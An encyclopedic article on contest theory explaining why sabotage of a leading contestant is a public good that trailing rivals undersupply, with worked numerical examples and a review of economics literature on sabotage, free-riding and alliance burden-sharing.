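# Sabotage as a public good: free-riding among rivals who trail a leader

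## Contests, sabotage and public goods

In economics, a contest is a competition in which each party spends resources it cannot recover, win or lose, to improve its chance of a prize. Examples include elections, lawsuits, patent races, promotions at work and wars. Contest theory is the branch of game theory that deals with these competitions. Its theorists mostly study how much the parties spend on improving their own performance, and less often how much they spend on harming their rivals'. When a contest has more than two parties, damage to one raises the chances of all the others, including those who did not contribute to the sabotage. Economists therefore describe sabotage in such a contest as a public good, and they expect the target's rivals to supply less of it than they would jointly like.

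### Effort and sabotage

Contestants can spend resources on effort, which raises their own performance, or on sabotage, which lowers a rival's. A drug company that runs more trials is exerting effort, as is a candidate who buys advertisements about their own record. *Sabotage in Contests* (Chowdhury and Gürtler, 2015), a survey of the economics literature, collects examples of sabotage from many fields. In the 1890s John H. Patterson, owner of the National Cash Register Company, sent salesmen to follow rival firms' salesmen from shop to shop and talk customers into cancelling the orders they had just placed. Male satin bowerbirds wreck the decorated structures that other males build to attract mates. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that if sabotage of AI projects is easy enough, a state could use it to keep a rival from obtaining highly capable systems, by means ranging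 from cyberattacks to destroying data centres.

Saboteurs act for material gain, while punishers often expect none and are reacting to a broken norm. Sabotage also differs from cheating, which means illegally improving one's own performance, as with doping, rather than harming a rival's. A boxer who puts an irritant on his gloves to blind his opponent is doing both.

Directed sabotage harms only one chosen rival. When the soup maker Progresso advertised that its rival Campbell's sold 95 soups containing monosodium glutamate, Campbell's US soup sales fell by 4 to 5 per cent. Any third soup maker could pick up some of the lost customers without paying for the advertisements. General sabotage harms all of the saboteur's rivals at once, as when an employee who wants to look better than everyone else in the office corrupts the software they all share.

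The leader is the contestant with the best chance of winning if nobody sabotages anybody. Every contestant behind the leader is a trailing rival.

### Who gains from damage to the leader

To work out how much an act of sabotage is worth, one needs a contest success function, which turns the contestants' strengths into their chances of winning. *Contest Functions*, by Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, compares it to the production functions that economists use for factories, except that its outputs are probabilities and its inputs work against each other. A contestant's chance of winning rises with its own effort and falls with everyone else's.

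The simplest version gives each contestant a chance equal to its own strength divided by the total strength in the contest:

pᵢ = xᵢ / (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ)

Here xᵢ is the strength of contestant i and pᵢ is its chance of winning. The rule works like a raffle, in which someone who holds two of the three tickets has a two-in-three chance of winning. The economist Gordon Tullock used it in 1980 to study rent-seeking, which is spending by firms and lobbies to try to win favours such as a monopoly licence. *Tournaments with a Standard* (2024) describes Tullock's model as arguably the most popular in the literature.

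If a leader of strength 2 faces a single rival of strength 1, their chances of winning are 66.7 and 33.3 per cent. If the rival halves the leader's strength, each has a 50 per cent chance. The rival gains all of the 16.7 percentage points that the leader loses.

With a second trailing rival of strength 1, the leader starts at 50 per cent and the others at 25 each. If one of them halves the leader's strength, as before, all three end up with a third. The leader again loses 16.7 points, but the saboteur gains only 8.3 of them, and the other 8.3 go to the rival who did nothing.

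The table sets these results beside what the same trailing rival could achieve by other means.

| Strengths at the start | Action by one trailing rival | Leader's chance | Acting rival's chance | Bystander's chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | None | 66.7% | 33.3% | – |
| 2 and 1 | Halves the leader's strength | 50% | 50% | – |
| 2 and 1 | Doubles its own strength | 50% | 50% | – |
| 2, 1 and 1 | None | 50% | 25% | 25% |
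| 2, 1 and 1 | Halves the leader's strength | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 2, 1 and 1 | Doubles its own strength | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| 2, 1 and 1 | Halves the strength of both rivals | 40% | 40% | 20% |

Against a single opponent, only the ratio of the two strengths matters, so a trailing rival gains as much from halving the leader's strength as from doubling its own, and would choose whichever was cheaper. With a third contestant present, doubling its own strength helps the rival more. This takes it from 25 to 40 per cent, with 10 points coming from the leader and 5 from the bystander, whereas halving the leader's strength takes it only to 33.3 per cent. If the two actions cost the same, the rival should therefore spend its money on effort. Amegashie (2013), in *Sabotage in Contests*, explains that a contestant's effort benefits only that contestant, whereas weakening one particular contestant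 benefits everybody else.

The last row of the table shows why it matters whether sabotage is directed or general. A rival that halves everyone else's strength has in effect doubled its own, and no bystander shares in the gain. Chowdhury and Gürtler make this point about a laboratory experiment by Harbring and Irlenbusch in which sabotage lowered the output of all the saboteur's opponents. General sabotage of this kind creates no public-good problem, so the discussion below of waiting for others to act applies to directed sabotage.

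In the example, the saboteur and the bystander split the leader's loss evenly only because they are equally strong. Under the ratio rule, damage to the leader does not change the odds between the other contestants, so each gains a share of the leader's loss in proportion to its own strength. Suppose the contestants have strengths of 4, 3 and 1, and therefore chances of winning of 50, 37.5 and 12.5 per cent. If the weakest sabotages the leader, halving its strength, the chances become 33.3, 50 and 16.7 per cent. The saboteur gains about 4 percentage points, while the bystander gains 12.5 and becomes the favourite.

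Jia and colleagues describe a more general form of the raffle rule, which raises each strength to some power before the division. A low power brings the chances close to equal, and a very high one makes the strongest contestant almost certain to win. With a power of 2, contestants with strengths of 2, 1 and 1 start with chances of 66.7, 16.7 and 16.7 per cent. Halving the leader's strength then lowers its chance by 33.3 percentage points, compared with 16.7 under the raffle rule. The rivals' combined gain is twice as large, but half of it still goes to the bystander.

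Some contests can also end without a winner, as when no firm in a patent race makes the invention. In these contests, part of the leader's loss goes to nobody, so the saboteur's share is even smaller. The arithmetic also holds everyone's effort fixed, but real contestants would adjust theirs once the leader had weakened.

### Public goods and free-riding

Economists call a good public if one person's use of it leaves no less for others and if nobody can keep others from using it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* gives the example of a streetlight. If Bob pays for one, he cannot stop his neighbour Sally from benefiting. In a contest, damage to the leader is a public good for all the other contestants, because each of them then faces a weaker leader and the saboteur cannot keep that advantage to itself.

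Unlike Bob's streetlight, which an extra neighbour does not dim, sabotage brings the saboteur less benefit when there are more contestants. The chances of winning must add up to 100 per cent, so more rivals share the points the leader loses. In the example, the saboteur's gain fell from 16.7 points to 8.3 even before any free-riding. Extra contestants therefore discourage sabotage both by shrinking the private reward and by raising the hope that someone else will do it.

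Trailing rivals free-ride on sabotage when they spend less than they would alone, or nothing, because others' spending brings them the same benefit. Suppose the prize is worth 100, so that each percentage point of winning probability is worth 1, and halving the leader's strength costs 10. A lone trailing rival pays 10 to gain 16.7, for a net gain of 6.7. With two trailing rivals, one who acts alone pays 10 to gain 8.3 and loses 1.7, while the other gains 8.3 without paying. If they split the cost equally, each has a net gain of 3.3. If neither acts, neither gains anything.

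Each rival does better by keeping its money, whatever the other does, so neither pays, although both would prefer splitting the bill to going without. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma, the standard example in game theory of self-interested choices leaving everyone worse off. The encyclopedia's entry illustrates the same pattern with a radio station that costs 150 and is worth 100 each to Bob and Sally.

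At a cost of 7, sabotage is worthwhile even for a rival acting alone, since it brings in 8.3. Each trailing rival would now rather act than leave the leader untouched, but would prefer that the other did it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* distinguishes the free-rider problem from free-riding itself. At a cost of 10 there is a free-rider problem but no free-riding, because neither rival acts. At a cost of 7, one rival may well act while the other free-rides. The leader is therefore safe at a cost of 10, but at 7 it is safe only as long as its rivals keep waiting for each other.

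The philosopher David Hume described the problem of free-riding in 1739–40. Two neighbours who own a meadow in common can agree to drain it, Hume wrote, because each can easily learn what the other thinks and each sees that the project will collapse if he fails to do his part. A thousand owners could not, because they would struggle to agree on a plan and each would look for an excuse to leave the trouble and expense to the rest. By this reasoning, two pursuers are more likely than twenty to act together against a leader.

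### Where the idea came from

In early contest models, such as Tullock's and the theory of promotion tournaments that Edward Lazear and Sherwin Rosen published in 1981, contestants chose only how hard to try and could not harm their rivals. Chowdhury and Gürtler credit two later papers as the first in economics to account for destructive behaviour in contests. One of them, *The Trouble with Tournaments* (Dye, 1984), is a short critique of pay schemes that reward workers for doing better than their peers. Besides sabotage, it covers the risk that workers would agree among themselves to work less hard.

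Lazear's *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics* (1989) is the standard treatment of sabotage in contests. When rewards depend on comparisons between workers, a worker can get ahead by holding a colleague back, and a larger gap between the winner's pay and the loser's strengthens the incentive to do so. Lazear concluded that firms gain from narrowing pay differences somewhat, because this reduces uncooperative behaviour. However, a smaller pay gap also weakens the incentive to work hard.

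Lazear asked how an employer could reduce sabotage. *Sabotage in Rent-Seeking Contests* (Konrad, 2000) moved the analysis from the workplace to lobbying and drew attention to the number of contestants. An interest group can spend money on promoting its own project or on undermining a particular competitor. Konrad noticed that undermining a competitor has a positive externality, because it also benefits contestants who had no share in the decision. He concluded that sabotage is a phenomenon of contests with few contestants. Amegashie reports that Konrad called the spread of gains to all the other contestants the dispersion effect. This effect cannot occur in a model with two contestants, because there is nobody else to benefit.

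Chowdhury and Gürtler later wrote that sabotage by one contestant against another "constitutes a public good for all other contestants", and that its supply declines as the number of contestants grows. They list adding contestants among the ways an organiser can curb sabotage. The reduction helps the organiser and protects the leader, but it hurts the trailing rivals, who could all have had better chances if they had shared the burden of sabotage.

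Münster (2006) argues in *Selection Tournaments, Sabotage, and Participation* that when there are three or more contestants, each has most reason to sabotage its most dangerous rival. Several rivals therefore have a motive to sabotage the leader, but each would prefer that another did it. The question is when this leads each rival to wait for another, so that the leader escapes sabotage.

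## Why each rival supplies too little sabotage

In the lobbying contests that Konrad studied, a lobby that promotes its own project gains ground on every competitor. If it undermines one competitor instead, it gains ground only on that competitor, and the other lobbies gain ground on that competitor too.

### Two kinds of spending

Konrad used a success function of the same ratio type as Tullock's raffle. Each contestant's strength depends on its own effort and on what its rivals do to it. Amegashie's survey gives a version for two contestants:

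p₁ = g(e₁ − s₂) / [g(e₁ − s₂) + g(e₂ − s₁)]

Here e₁ is contestant 1's effort, s₂ is contestant 2's sabotage of contestant 1, and g is an increasing function. Contestant 1 can improve its chance of winning by raising e₁, which adds to its own strength, or by raising s₁, which reduces its opponent's.

A larger field gives each contestant more decisions to make. In the general problem that Chowdhury and Gürtler set out, a contestant in a field of ten chooses its own effort and nine separate amounts of sabotage, one for each rival. It increases each of these until the burden of another unit would outweigh the benefit. If that is true of even the first unit, the contestant chooses none of that activity.

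### Why effort gains on sabotage

Suppose equally strong contestants compete under the raffle rule, and one of them can raise its own strength by 1 per cent or lower one rival's by 1 per cent. With two contestants, either action adds 0.25 percentage points to its chance of winning. With three, effort adds 0.22 points and sabotage 0.11. With ten, effort adds 0.09 points and sabotage 0.01.

When contestants are equal, effort helps a contestant as much as sabotaging every rival would. Directed sabotage weakens only one rival, so the gain from it is the gain from effort divided by the number of rivals.

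Chowdhury and Gürtler make the same argument for contests in which the best performance wins, so it does not depend on the raffle rule. A contestant who works harder is more likely to outperform each of its opponents, but sabotaging one opponent improves its chances against only that opponent.

A saboteur may also be unable to harm some opponents. Chowdhury and Gürtler describe a model by Chen in which a firm considers outside candidates for a promotion. The firm's own employees can sabotage each other but not the outsiders, whereas effort improves their chances against everyone. They therefore shift from sabotage towards effort.

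Effort has a much smaller advantage over sabotage in a contest with one dominant leader than in a field of ten equals. If the leader has a 50 per cent chance of winning, a trailing rival that lowers the leader's strength by 1 per cent gains at least half as much as it would by raising its own strength by 1 per cent, however many other rivals there are. Both gains shrink as the rival's own chance of winning shrinks, so it may still decide that neither is worth the money.

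The dispersion effect makes sabotage what Konrad called a "small number" phenomenon. As the number of contestants grows, a saboteur's own gain shrinks. Once it falls below the cost of the first unit of sabotage, sabotage stops, even though the contestants as a group might still gain a great deal from it.

### What happens to total spending

In contests without sabotage, total spending normally rises with the number of contestants. In Tullock's raffle, two equal contestants together spend half the value of the prize, four spend three-quarters and ten spend nine-tenths. Amegashie calls this the competition effect in a survey, and credits Konrad with showing that it may not hold when sabotage is possible. Newcomers add their own effort but also lead everyone to sabotage less, so total spending can rise or fall.

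Konrad found that, for a fixed number of contestants, the possibility of sabotage may increase spending on lobbying. This raises the dissipation rate, which is the share of the prize's value that contestants use up competing for it.

In a simple promotion contest between two workers, however, the total stays the same. Amegashie's survey works through this case. Each worker's output is their own effort, minus the other's sabotage, plus luck, and the higher output wins. A unit of effort puts a worker one unit further ahead, and so does a unit of sabotage. If the two cost the same, only their sum matters, and each worker increases it until

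f(0)V = C′(e + s)

The benefit of one more unit of effort or sabotage is f(0)V, where V is the value of the prize and f(0) is how much an extra unit of lead adds to the chance of winning when the workers are level. The cost of that unit is C′. If sabotage is impossible, s is zero and the condition becomes f(0)V = C′(e), so each worker puts the same total into effort alone. Any sabotage therefore replaces an equal amount of effort.

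The equation does not determine how the two workers divide their spending between effort and sabotage. With a third equal worker, a unit of effort would put a worker further ahead of both rivals, while a unit of sabotage would put them further ahead of only the rival it targets. If effort and sabotage had the same price, the workers would therefore spend only on effort.

Sabotage can also reduce effort by discouraging its likely victims. Chowdhury and Gürtler point out that this may be good for society when the effort is wasteful, as when employees compete to flatter or bribe the manager who decides on a promotion.

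### Amegashie's simulations

Amegashie (2012), in *Productive versus destructive efforts in contests*, reached the small-number result with a different model, a contest in two stages. In the first stage, contestants can spend resources to raise a rival's cost of effort. In the second, they compete in an ordinary Tullock contest at the resulting costs. Sabotage therefore makes the victim's later effort more expensive rather than destroying what the victim has already achieved.

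When two contestants compete for a small prize, neither sabotages the other, and effort rises with the value of the prize. Above a certain value, effort stays constant, and a larger prize leads only to more sabotage.

Amegashie could not derive a general formula for contests with more players and ran numerical simulations instead. In the simulations, players in large contests did not engage in sabotage.

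Chowdhury and Gürtler describe the argument about the number of contestants as theoretically robust, and the simulations support this well because they vary both the timing of sabotage and the way it does harm. But Amegashie's contestants are identical, so there is no leader. The results for two contestants also suggest that the size at which a contest becomes too large for sabotage depends on the prize, and may be higher when the prize is more valuable.

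Contestants may also be unsure how many others they face. Stäbler (2024), in *Disclosure Policy in Contests with Sabotage and Group Size Uncertainty*, extended Konrad's approach to this case and concluded that hiding the number of contestants should leave average sabotage unchanged. Contestants who know the number sabotage more in small fields than in large ones, while those who don't know it choose one level based on how likely each size is. In the laboratory, however, groups of three to five sabotaged more than the theory predicts.

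### A worked example

The following example, which is not a model from the literature, shows how large the shortfall can be. It holds everyone's effort fixed so that sabotage is the only decision.

The leader has a strength of a = 4. The k trailing rivals have a combined strength of T = 4, split equally among them. The prize is worth V = 100 to whoever wins, and each unit of sabotage costs c = 1. If the rivals together supply X units, the leader's strength falls to a/(1 + X), so one unit halves it and three units cut it to a quarter.

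Under the raffle rule, each rival's chance of winning is

(T/k) / (T + a/(1 + X))

A rival stops buying sabotage when the last bit adds exactly as much to the value of its chance as it costs. Economists call this the first-order condition. Here it is

V(T/k)a = c(T(1 + X) + a)²

With these numbers, this simplifies to X = 10/√k − 2, and the leader's chance of winning is 1/(2 + X). If the formula gives a negative X, the rivals supply no sabotage.

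The joint optimum is the amount of sabotage that would maximise the rivals' combined payoff, which is 100 times their combined chance of winning, minus the cost of the sabotage. That payoff depends on the rivals' total strength, not on how many of them share it, so the joint optimum is X = 8 in every row of the table. At that level, the leader would have a 10 per cent chance of winning and the rivals would have a combined payoff of 82.

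| Trailing rivals (k) | Sabotage bought (X) | Leader's chance | Share of the benefit each rival ignores | Rivals' combined payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 10% | 0% | 82 |
| 2 | 5.07 | 14% | 50% | 80.8 |
| 4 | 3 | 20% | 75% | 77 |
| 16 | 0.5 | 40% | 94% | 59.5 |
| 25 | 0 | 50% | 96% | 50 |

A lone rival buys the jointly optimal amount of sabotage because it receives the whole benefit. When there are four rivals, each receives only a quarter of what the leader loses and ignores the three-quarters that go to the others. Once they have bought 3 units in total, a little more sabotage would bring the group four times what it cost, but the rival who bought it would only break even, so none of them buys more.

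With 25 rivals, the first unit of sabotage would cut the leader's chance from 50 to 33.3 per cent. The rivals as a group would gain 16.7 at a cost of 1, but each rival's share of the gain is only 0.67, so none of them supplies it. The leader keeps its 50 per cent chance, and the rivals' combined payoff is 50 when it could have been 82.

The losses from free-riding are much smaller when there are few rivals. Two rivals supply a little under two-thirds of the jointly optimal amount of sabotage, yet their combined payoff is only 1.2 below the maximum. In this example, the first units of sabotage do most of the damage, and two rivals have enough incentive to supply them. Free-riding causes large losses for the group only when it also prevents rivals from supplying these first units.

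The number of rivals at which sabotage stops depends on the stakes. In this example it stops when k reaches

(V/c) × p(1 − p)

where p is the leader's chance of winning before any sabotage. With a prize of 100, a cost of 1 and a leader at 50 per cent, this gives 25. Doubling the prize raises it to 50, and so does halving the cost of sabotage. Twenty-five rivals may therefore be too many to sabotage a leader over a modest prize, but not over a very valuable one.

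"Too little" here means too little for the trailing rivals. The leader would prefer none, and outsiders may agree, since sabotage uses up resources and often destroys something useful. But sabotage sometimes helps outsiders. Chowdhury and Gürtler give the example of a politician who exposes an opponent's lies. Economists count this as sabotage because it damages a rival's chances, but it also helps voters choose. If several candidates each wait for another to expose the lies, the voters lose out too.

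### Splitting the opposition and adding to it

In the table, the rivals' total strength stays the same as their number grows, so twenty-five rivals are together as strong as one. This happens when an alliance breaks up or a large competitor splits into several small ones. The consequences for the leader are quite different when newcomers join the contest with strength of their own.

Suppose every trailing rival has a strength of 1, so their total strength T equals their number k. The leader still has a strength of 4, the prize is still worth 100 and sabotage still costs 1 a unit. The first-order condition now gives X = 16/k − 1.

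| Trailing rivals (k) | Leader's chance with no sabotage | Sabotage bought (X) | Leader's chance after sabotage | Joint optimum for the rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 15 | 20% | 15 |
| 2 | 67% | 7 | 20% | 11.1 |
| 4 | 50% | 3 | 20% | 8 |
| 8 | 33% | 1 | 20% | 5.6 |
| 16 | 20% | 0 | 20% | 3.8 |

Sabotage again falls to zero as the number of rivals grows, but the leader's chance of winning stays at 20 per cent in every row. A single rival lowers it to that level through sabotage alone, while sixteen rivals do so just by competing. With more than sixteen rivals, the leader's chance falls below 20 per cent without any sabotage.

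The level stays at 20 per cent because of the point at which a rival stops buying. In this example, a rival of strength s is willing to pay for sabotage until the leader's chance has fallen to

√(ca / Vs)

This expression depends on the rival's own strength, because a stronger rival gains a larger share of whatever the leader loses. It does not depend on the number of other rivals. Splitting the opposition makes each rival weaker, so each stops sabotaging while the leader's chance of winning is still high. When newcomers arrive, the existing rivals keep the same stopping point because they are as strong as before, but competition from the newcomers lowers the leader's chance, so less sabotage is needed to reach that point.

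Free-riding still hurts the rivals when newcomers arrive. Acting jointly, sixteen rivals would buy 3.8 units of sabotage and reduce the leader's chance of winning to 5 per cent, but acting separately they buy none. The new competition also hurts the original rival, whose chance of winning falls from 80 per cent when it faces the leader alone to 5 per cent when fifteen similar rivals join.

A leader cannot judge its safety well by counting its rivals. It benefits when its opponents split up, but many capable newcomers are at least as dangerous to it as a few determined saboteurs.

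### If effort can change

Both tables hold effort fixed, which probably makes sabotage look more attractive than it would be in a large field. Suppose that in the first table, where the rivals share a total strength of 4, each rival could also use effort to raise its own strength, at a cost of 1 per unit. Before anyone has acted, a lone rival would gain at a rate of 25 per unit from sabotage and about 6 from effort. With two rivals, each would still gain more from sabotage, at 12.5 against 9.4. With three, each would gain more from effort, at 10.4 against 8.3. With 25, each would gain about 12 from effort and 1 from sabotage.

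Damaging the leader could also change how hard everyone else competes. Chowdhury and Gürtler describe a model by Kräkel in which contestants first decide whether to help or sabotage each other and then choose their efforts. Sabotage that brings an opponent down to one's own level makes the race close, so both contestants have to work hard. A contestant may therefore refrain from sabotage, or even help its opponent, to make the competition less intense. A trailing rival that expected a close race after weakening the leader would have a reason not to sabotage it, even if no other rival stood to gain.

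### Who pays

The first-order condition determines the total amount of sabotage, but not who supplies it. Suppose four equal rivals supply 3 units in total. If each supplies 0.75 units, each gets a payoff of 19.25. If one supplies all 3, it gets 17 and the others get 20 each. In both cases, no rival could gain by changing its own amount while the others kept theirs the same. Even the rival that supplies all 3 units does better than the 12.5 each rival would get if nobody sabotaged the leader.

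This follows from linear costs, meaning every unit costs the same no matter who buys it or how many they have already bought. If each further unit cost a rival more than its last, equal rivals would share the work, because four small purchases would together cost less than one large one.

Linear costs also mean that one rival's spending replaces another's. If an outsider did 2 units of damage to the leader, the four rivals would reduce their combined purchases from 3 units to 1, and the leader would be no worse off. Only an outsider who did more than 3 units of damage would change the leader's chances.

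Differences between the rivals can determine which of them sabotages the leader. If one of the four were stronger than the rest, it would want to continue after the others had stopped, because it would gain a larger share of what the leader lost. The others would then leave all the sabotage to it.

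## What each trailing rival has at stake

Many real contestants care who beats them. The worked example left this out by giving 100 to the winner and nothing to anyone else, so a losing rival was equally badly off whoever won. A moderate candidate for a party's nomination may accept losing to another moderate but dread a victory for the front-runner, and a country may fear one powerful neighbour more than any other.

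A contestant's stake in winning is what it gains by winning the prize. Its stake in stopping the leader is how much worse off it is if the leader wins than if another rival does. In the example so far, each rival had a stake in winning of 100 and no stake in stopping the leader.

### Winning the prize or stopping the leader

In the worked example, X units of sabotage reduce the leader's chance of winning to 1/(2 + X). A small additional amount of sabotage lowers that chance at a rate of 1/(2 + X)² per unit.

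When k equal rivals care only about winning, each buys sabotage until (100/k)/(2 + X)² = 1, so the total falls as k grows.

Suppose instead that each rival loses D = 100 if the leader wins and does not care which rival wins otherwise. Each percentage point taken off the leader's chance is then worth a full point to every rival. Each rival stops buying sabotage when 100/(2 + X)² = 1, so X is 8 whether there is one rival or twenty-five. The leader is left with a 10 per cent chance and gains nothing from having its opposition split among more rivals.

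These rivals still supply too little sabotage by their own standards. Four of them would together lose 400 if the leader won, so they would jointly want total sabotage X to satisfy 400/(2 + X)² = 1. That gives 18 units and leaves the leader a 5 per cent chance of winning.

The table compares these results with a mixed case, in which each rival has a stake of 100 in winning and a stake of 20 in stopping the leader.

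| Trailing rivals (k) | Bought if they care only about winning | Bought if they care only about stopping the leader | Joint optimum if they care only about stopping the leader | Bought in the mixed case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8.95 |
| 2 | 5.07 | 8 | 12.1 | 6.37 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 | 18 | 4.71 |
| 16 | 0.5 | 8 | 38 | 3.12 |
| 25 | 0 | 8 | 48 | 2.90 |

Economist Hal Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* proves a general version of the result for rivals who only want to stop the leader. The paper studies computer systems whose reliability depends on the combined efforts of several people. If the people are identical and each gets the full benefit of a reliable system, their total effort stays the same as more of them join, even though the ideal total rises.

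Since the total is fixed, the rivals can disagree only about how to divide it. If four of them split the 8 units equally, each contributes 2 and has an expected loss of 10 from a possible win by the leader, which leaves it 12 worse off. If one contributes all 8, it is 18 worse off, while the others are only 10 worse off. Without any sabotage, each would have an expected loss of 50, so even a rival that had to contribute all 8 units would prefer that to leaving the leader alone.

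A rival can also dread losing without having any particular reason to stop the leader. Suppose each of four rivals loses 100 if anyone else wins, whoever that is. Its payoff is then −100 plus 100 times its own chance of winning. Nothing it does changes the −100, so it behaves like a rival that cares only about winning, and the four buy 3 units. This reduces the leader's chance from 50 to 20 per cent. From each rival's point of view, though, 22.5 of those 30 points go to the other three rivals, whose victory would be just as bad, so its chance of losing falls only from 87.5 to 80 per cent.

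Even a contestant that would suffer terribly if the leader won may have only a small stake in stopping it, because that stake depends on how much worse the leader's win would be than a win by another rival. Baik, in *Contests with Alternative Public‐Good Prizes*, reached a similar conclusion about a society whose members compete over which of two outcomes everyone will get. Each member's effort depends only on the difference between the values that member places on the two outcomes.

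Most contestants probably have some of each stake. If each rival has a stake in winning of V and a stake in stopping the leader of D, the total they buy is

X = √(V/k + D) − 2

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. As the number of rivals grows, V/k shrinks towards zero but D does not. In this example, sabotage never stops completely if D is above 4, even when V is 100. A rather small dislike of the leader in particular is therefore enough to keep a divided field sabotaging it, although at a much lower level than the rivals would jointly choose.

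### When the rivals are unequal

Now suppose two trailing rivals have strengths of 3 and 1, and both care only about winning. The stronger one receives three-quarters of whatever the leader loses, so it keeps buying sabotage until 75/(2 + X)² = 1, at 6.66 units. The weaker one receives a quarter and would stop at 3 units. At 6.66 units, a little more sabotage would bring the weaker rival only a third of what it cost.

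The stronger rival therefore provides all 6.66 units of sabotage and the weaker provides none. The leader's chance of winning falls from 50 to 11.5 per cent. The stronger rival's chance rises from 37.5 to 66.3 per cent, and the weaker rival's from 12.5 to 22.1 per cent.

Two rivals with strengths of 2 each would have produced only 5.07 units of sabotage. When costs are linear, the rival that gains most determines the total, so a leader faces more sabotage from one strong rival and one weak one than from two of middling strength.

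Olson and Zeckhauser (1966), in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, described the same pattern among allied countries. In their example, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis pay the same price for military forces, but Big Atlantis places a higher absolute value on defence and would buy more of it alone. Once allied, Big Atlantis cuts back only until their combined forces match what it would have bought alone. That is more than Little Atlantis would have paid for, so Little Atlantis buys nothing.

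This result assumes that a country's willingness to pay for more defence does not depend on how much it has already given up. When Olson and Zeckhauser dropped that assumption, the small ally could contribute something. But the large ally's share of the costs still exceeded its share of the benefits, so the small ally was in effect exploiting the large one.

Olson and Zeckhauser used 1964 figures for 14 NATO members to test whether large allies carry a disproportionate burden. If they do, countries with bigger economies should spend a larger percentage of their income on defence. The United States spent 9 per cent and Luxembourg 1.7 per cent. The rank correlation between the size of the economy and the percentage spent was 0.49, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly. With only 14 countries, this is modest support, though the pattern held when they took income per person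 into account.

Olson and Zeckhauser also found an exception: small allies do not shift the burden to large ones if each country uses none of the help it gets from allies to relieve its own budget. They thought countries were likely to behave this way in all-out war or extreme insecurity, and noted that Britain kept up its war effort between 1941 and 1944 even as American forces grew. Trailing rivals that felt as threatened as Britain did might likewise keep up their sabotage when others joined in. The exception affects only how allies divide the burden, and they still supply too little in total.

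In Olson and Zeckhauser's model, the "larger" ally is the one that values the common good more, which need not be the stronger country. The strongest rival gains most from sabotaging the leader if the rivals care only about winning, but if they want to stop the leader, the most threatened rival gains most, and it may be weak. If one rival would lose 100 from the leader's victory and another would lose 50, the first provides all 8 units of sabotage, regardless of which is stronger.

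### The cost of sabotage and who acts first

Rivals may also differ in how much sabotage costs them. Varian showed that, when efforts add up and costs are linear, the contributor with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does everything. That contributor may not be the one with the lowest cost. In the example with strengths of 3 and 1, suppose the weaker rival could sabotage the leader at half the stronger rival's cost. The stronger would still have the higher ratio, at 75 to 1 against 25 to 0.5, and would spend 6.66 on damage that the weaker could have done for 3.33.

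So far the rivals have chosen at the same time. Varian considered contributors who act in turn, and found that they contribute the same total as when they act at once, or less. The first to act can refuse to contribute and leave the other to decide how much to contribute.

Suppose again that both rivals pay 1 per unit of sabotage. If the stronger rival goes first and buys nothing, the weaker buys 3 units, and the leader has a 20 per cent chance of winning instead of 11.5 per cent. The stronger rival gets a payoff of 60, slightly more than the 59.7 it would get by buying 6.66 units itself. The weaker gets 17, still more than the 12.5 it would get without any sabotage.

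This works only if the stronger rival cannot change its mind. Once the weaker had bought 3 units, the stronger would want to buy another 3.66. A weaker rival that expected this would buy nothing and wait. Olson and Zeckhauser made a similar point about bargaining between allies. A large country has trouble threatening to withhold its contribution, because it would lose so much by carrying out the threat.

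### What happens when budgets change

Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986), in *On the private provision of public goods*, studied people who divide their wealth between private consumption and voluntary contributions to a public good. Two of their theorems bear on how much each rival would contribute to sabotage.

One theorem shows that if people want more of both the public good and private consumption as they become richer, there is only one Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of choices where nobody can do better by changing only their own. The equilibrium determines both the total amount of the public good and who contributes. After two other economists objected to the original proof, Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1992) gave a clearer one in *Uniqueness of Nash equilibrium in private provision of public goods*.

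The rivals in the worked example value each unit of money equally however much they have, so the example does not meet the theorem's condition. A richer rival would not want more sabotage, which is why equal rivals could divide the same total in many different ways.

Under the other theorem, known as the neutrality theorem, moving wealth between contributors does not change the total amount of the public good, provided that nobody loses more than they were contributing. Contributors raise or cut their contributions by exactly the amount they gain or lose. Peter Warr established the result first, in 1983, according to Faias, Moreno‐García and Myles (2020), who review it and its extensions in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*.

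Faias and colleagues also prove that, when everyone has the same tastes, people whose wealth is below a certain level contribute nothing, and everyone else contributes all their wealth above that level. Suppose the level is 60 and three rivals, all equally keen to stop the leader, have budgets of 100, 70 and 50. They spend 40, 10 and nothing on sabotage, for a total of 50. If the richest gives 20 to the second, the two spend 20 and 30, and the total is still 50. The gift buys no extra sabotage, but the richest rival doesn't lose by it, because it spends 20 less on sabotage itself.

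The theorem does not apply if the transfer involves a rival that was not contributing or causes one to stop. Moving money from the poorest rival to the richest, for example, would increase total sabotage, because the poorest had no contribution to cut. Faias and colleagues cite James Andreoni's result that only the richest person contributes when there are many potential contributors. With many rivals, therefore, the budgets of all but the richest might make no difference to how much sabotage the leader faces.

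Neutrality holds when money is redistributed between rivals, but not when strength is. Changing two rivals' strengths from 2 and 2 to 3 and 1 raised sabotage from 5.07 to 6.66 units, because the stronger rival then stood to gain a larger share of what the leader lost.

### Rising costs spread the burden

The strongest rival carries out all the sabotage only if each further act is no harder than the last. In practice, it may use up its easiest targets or its best agents while a weaker rival still has easy opportunities.

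Suppose the first small amount of sabotage costs a rival almost nothing, but the price rises by 1 with each unit that the rival has already supplied. Rivals with strengths of 3 and 1 who care only about winning now buy until

75/(2 + X)² = x₁ and 25/(2 + X)² = x₂

where x₁ and x₂ are the amounts that the stronger and the weaker supply, and X is their sum. The stronger supplies 2.56 units and the weaker 0.85. The weaker now does a quarter of the sabotage, in line with its share of the benefit. It pays only a tenth of the total cost, however, because the stronger has moved on to more expensive units.

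Olson and Zeckhauser gave a reason why small allies spend more on defence than the simple model implies. A small country can raise a considerable conventional force with the first few per cent of its income, before it has to call up people it can less easily spare. But they doubted that differences in cost would usually outweigh the large differences in how much allies value defence.

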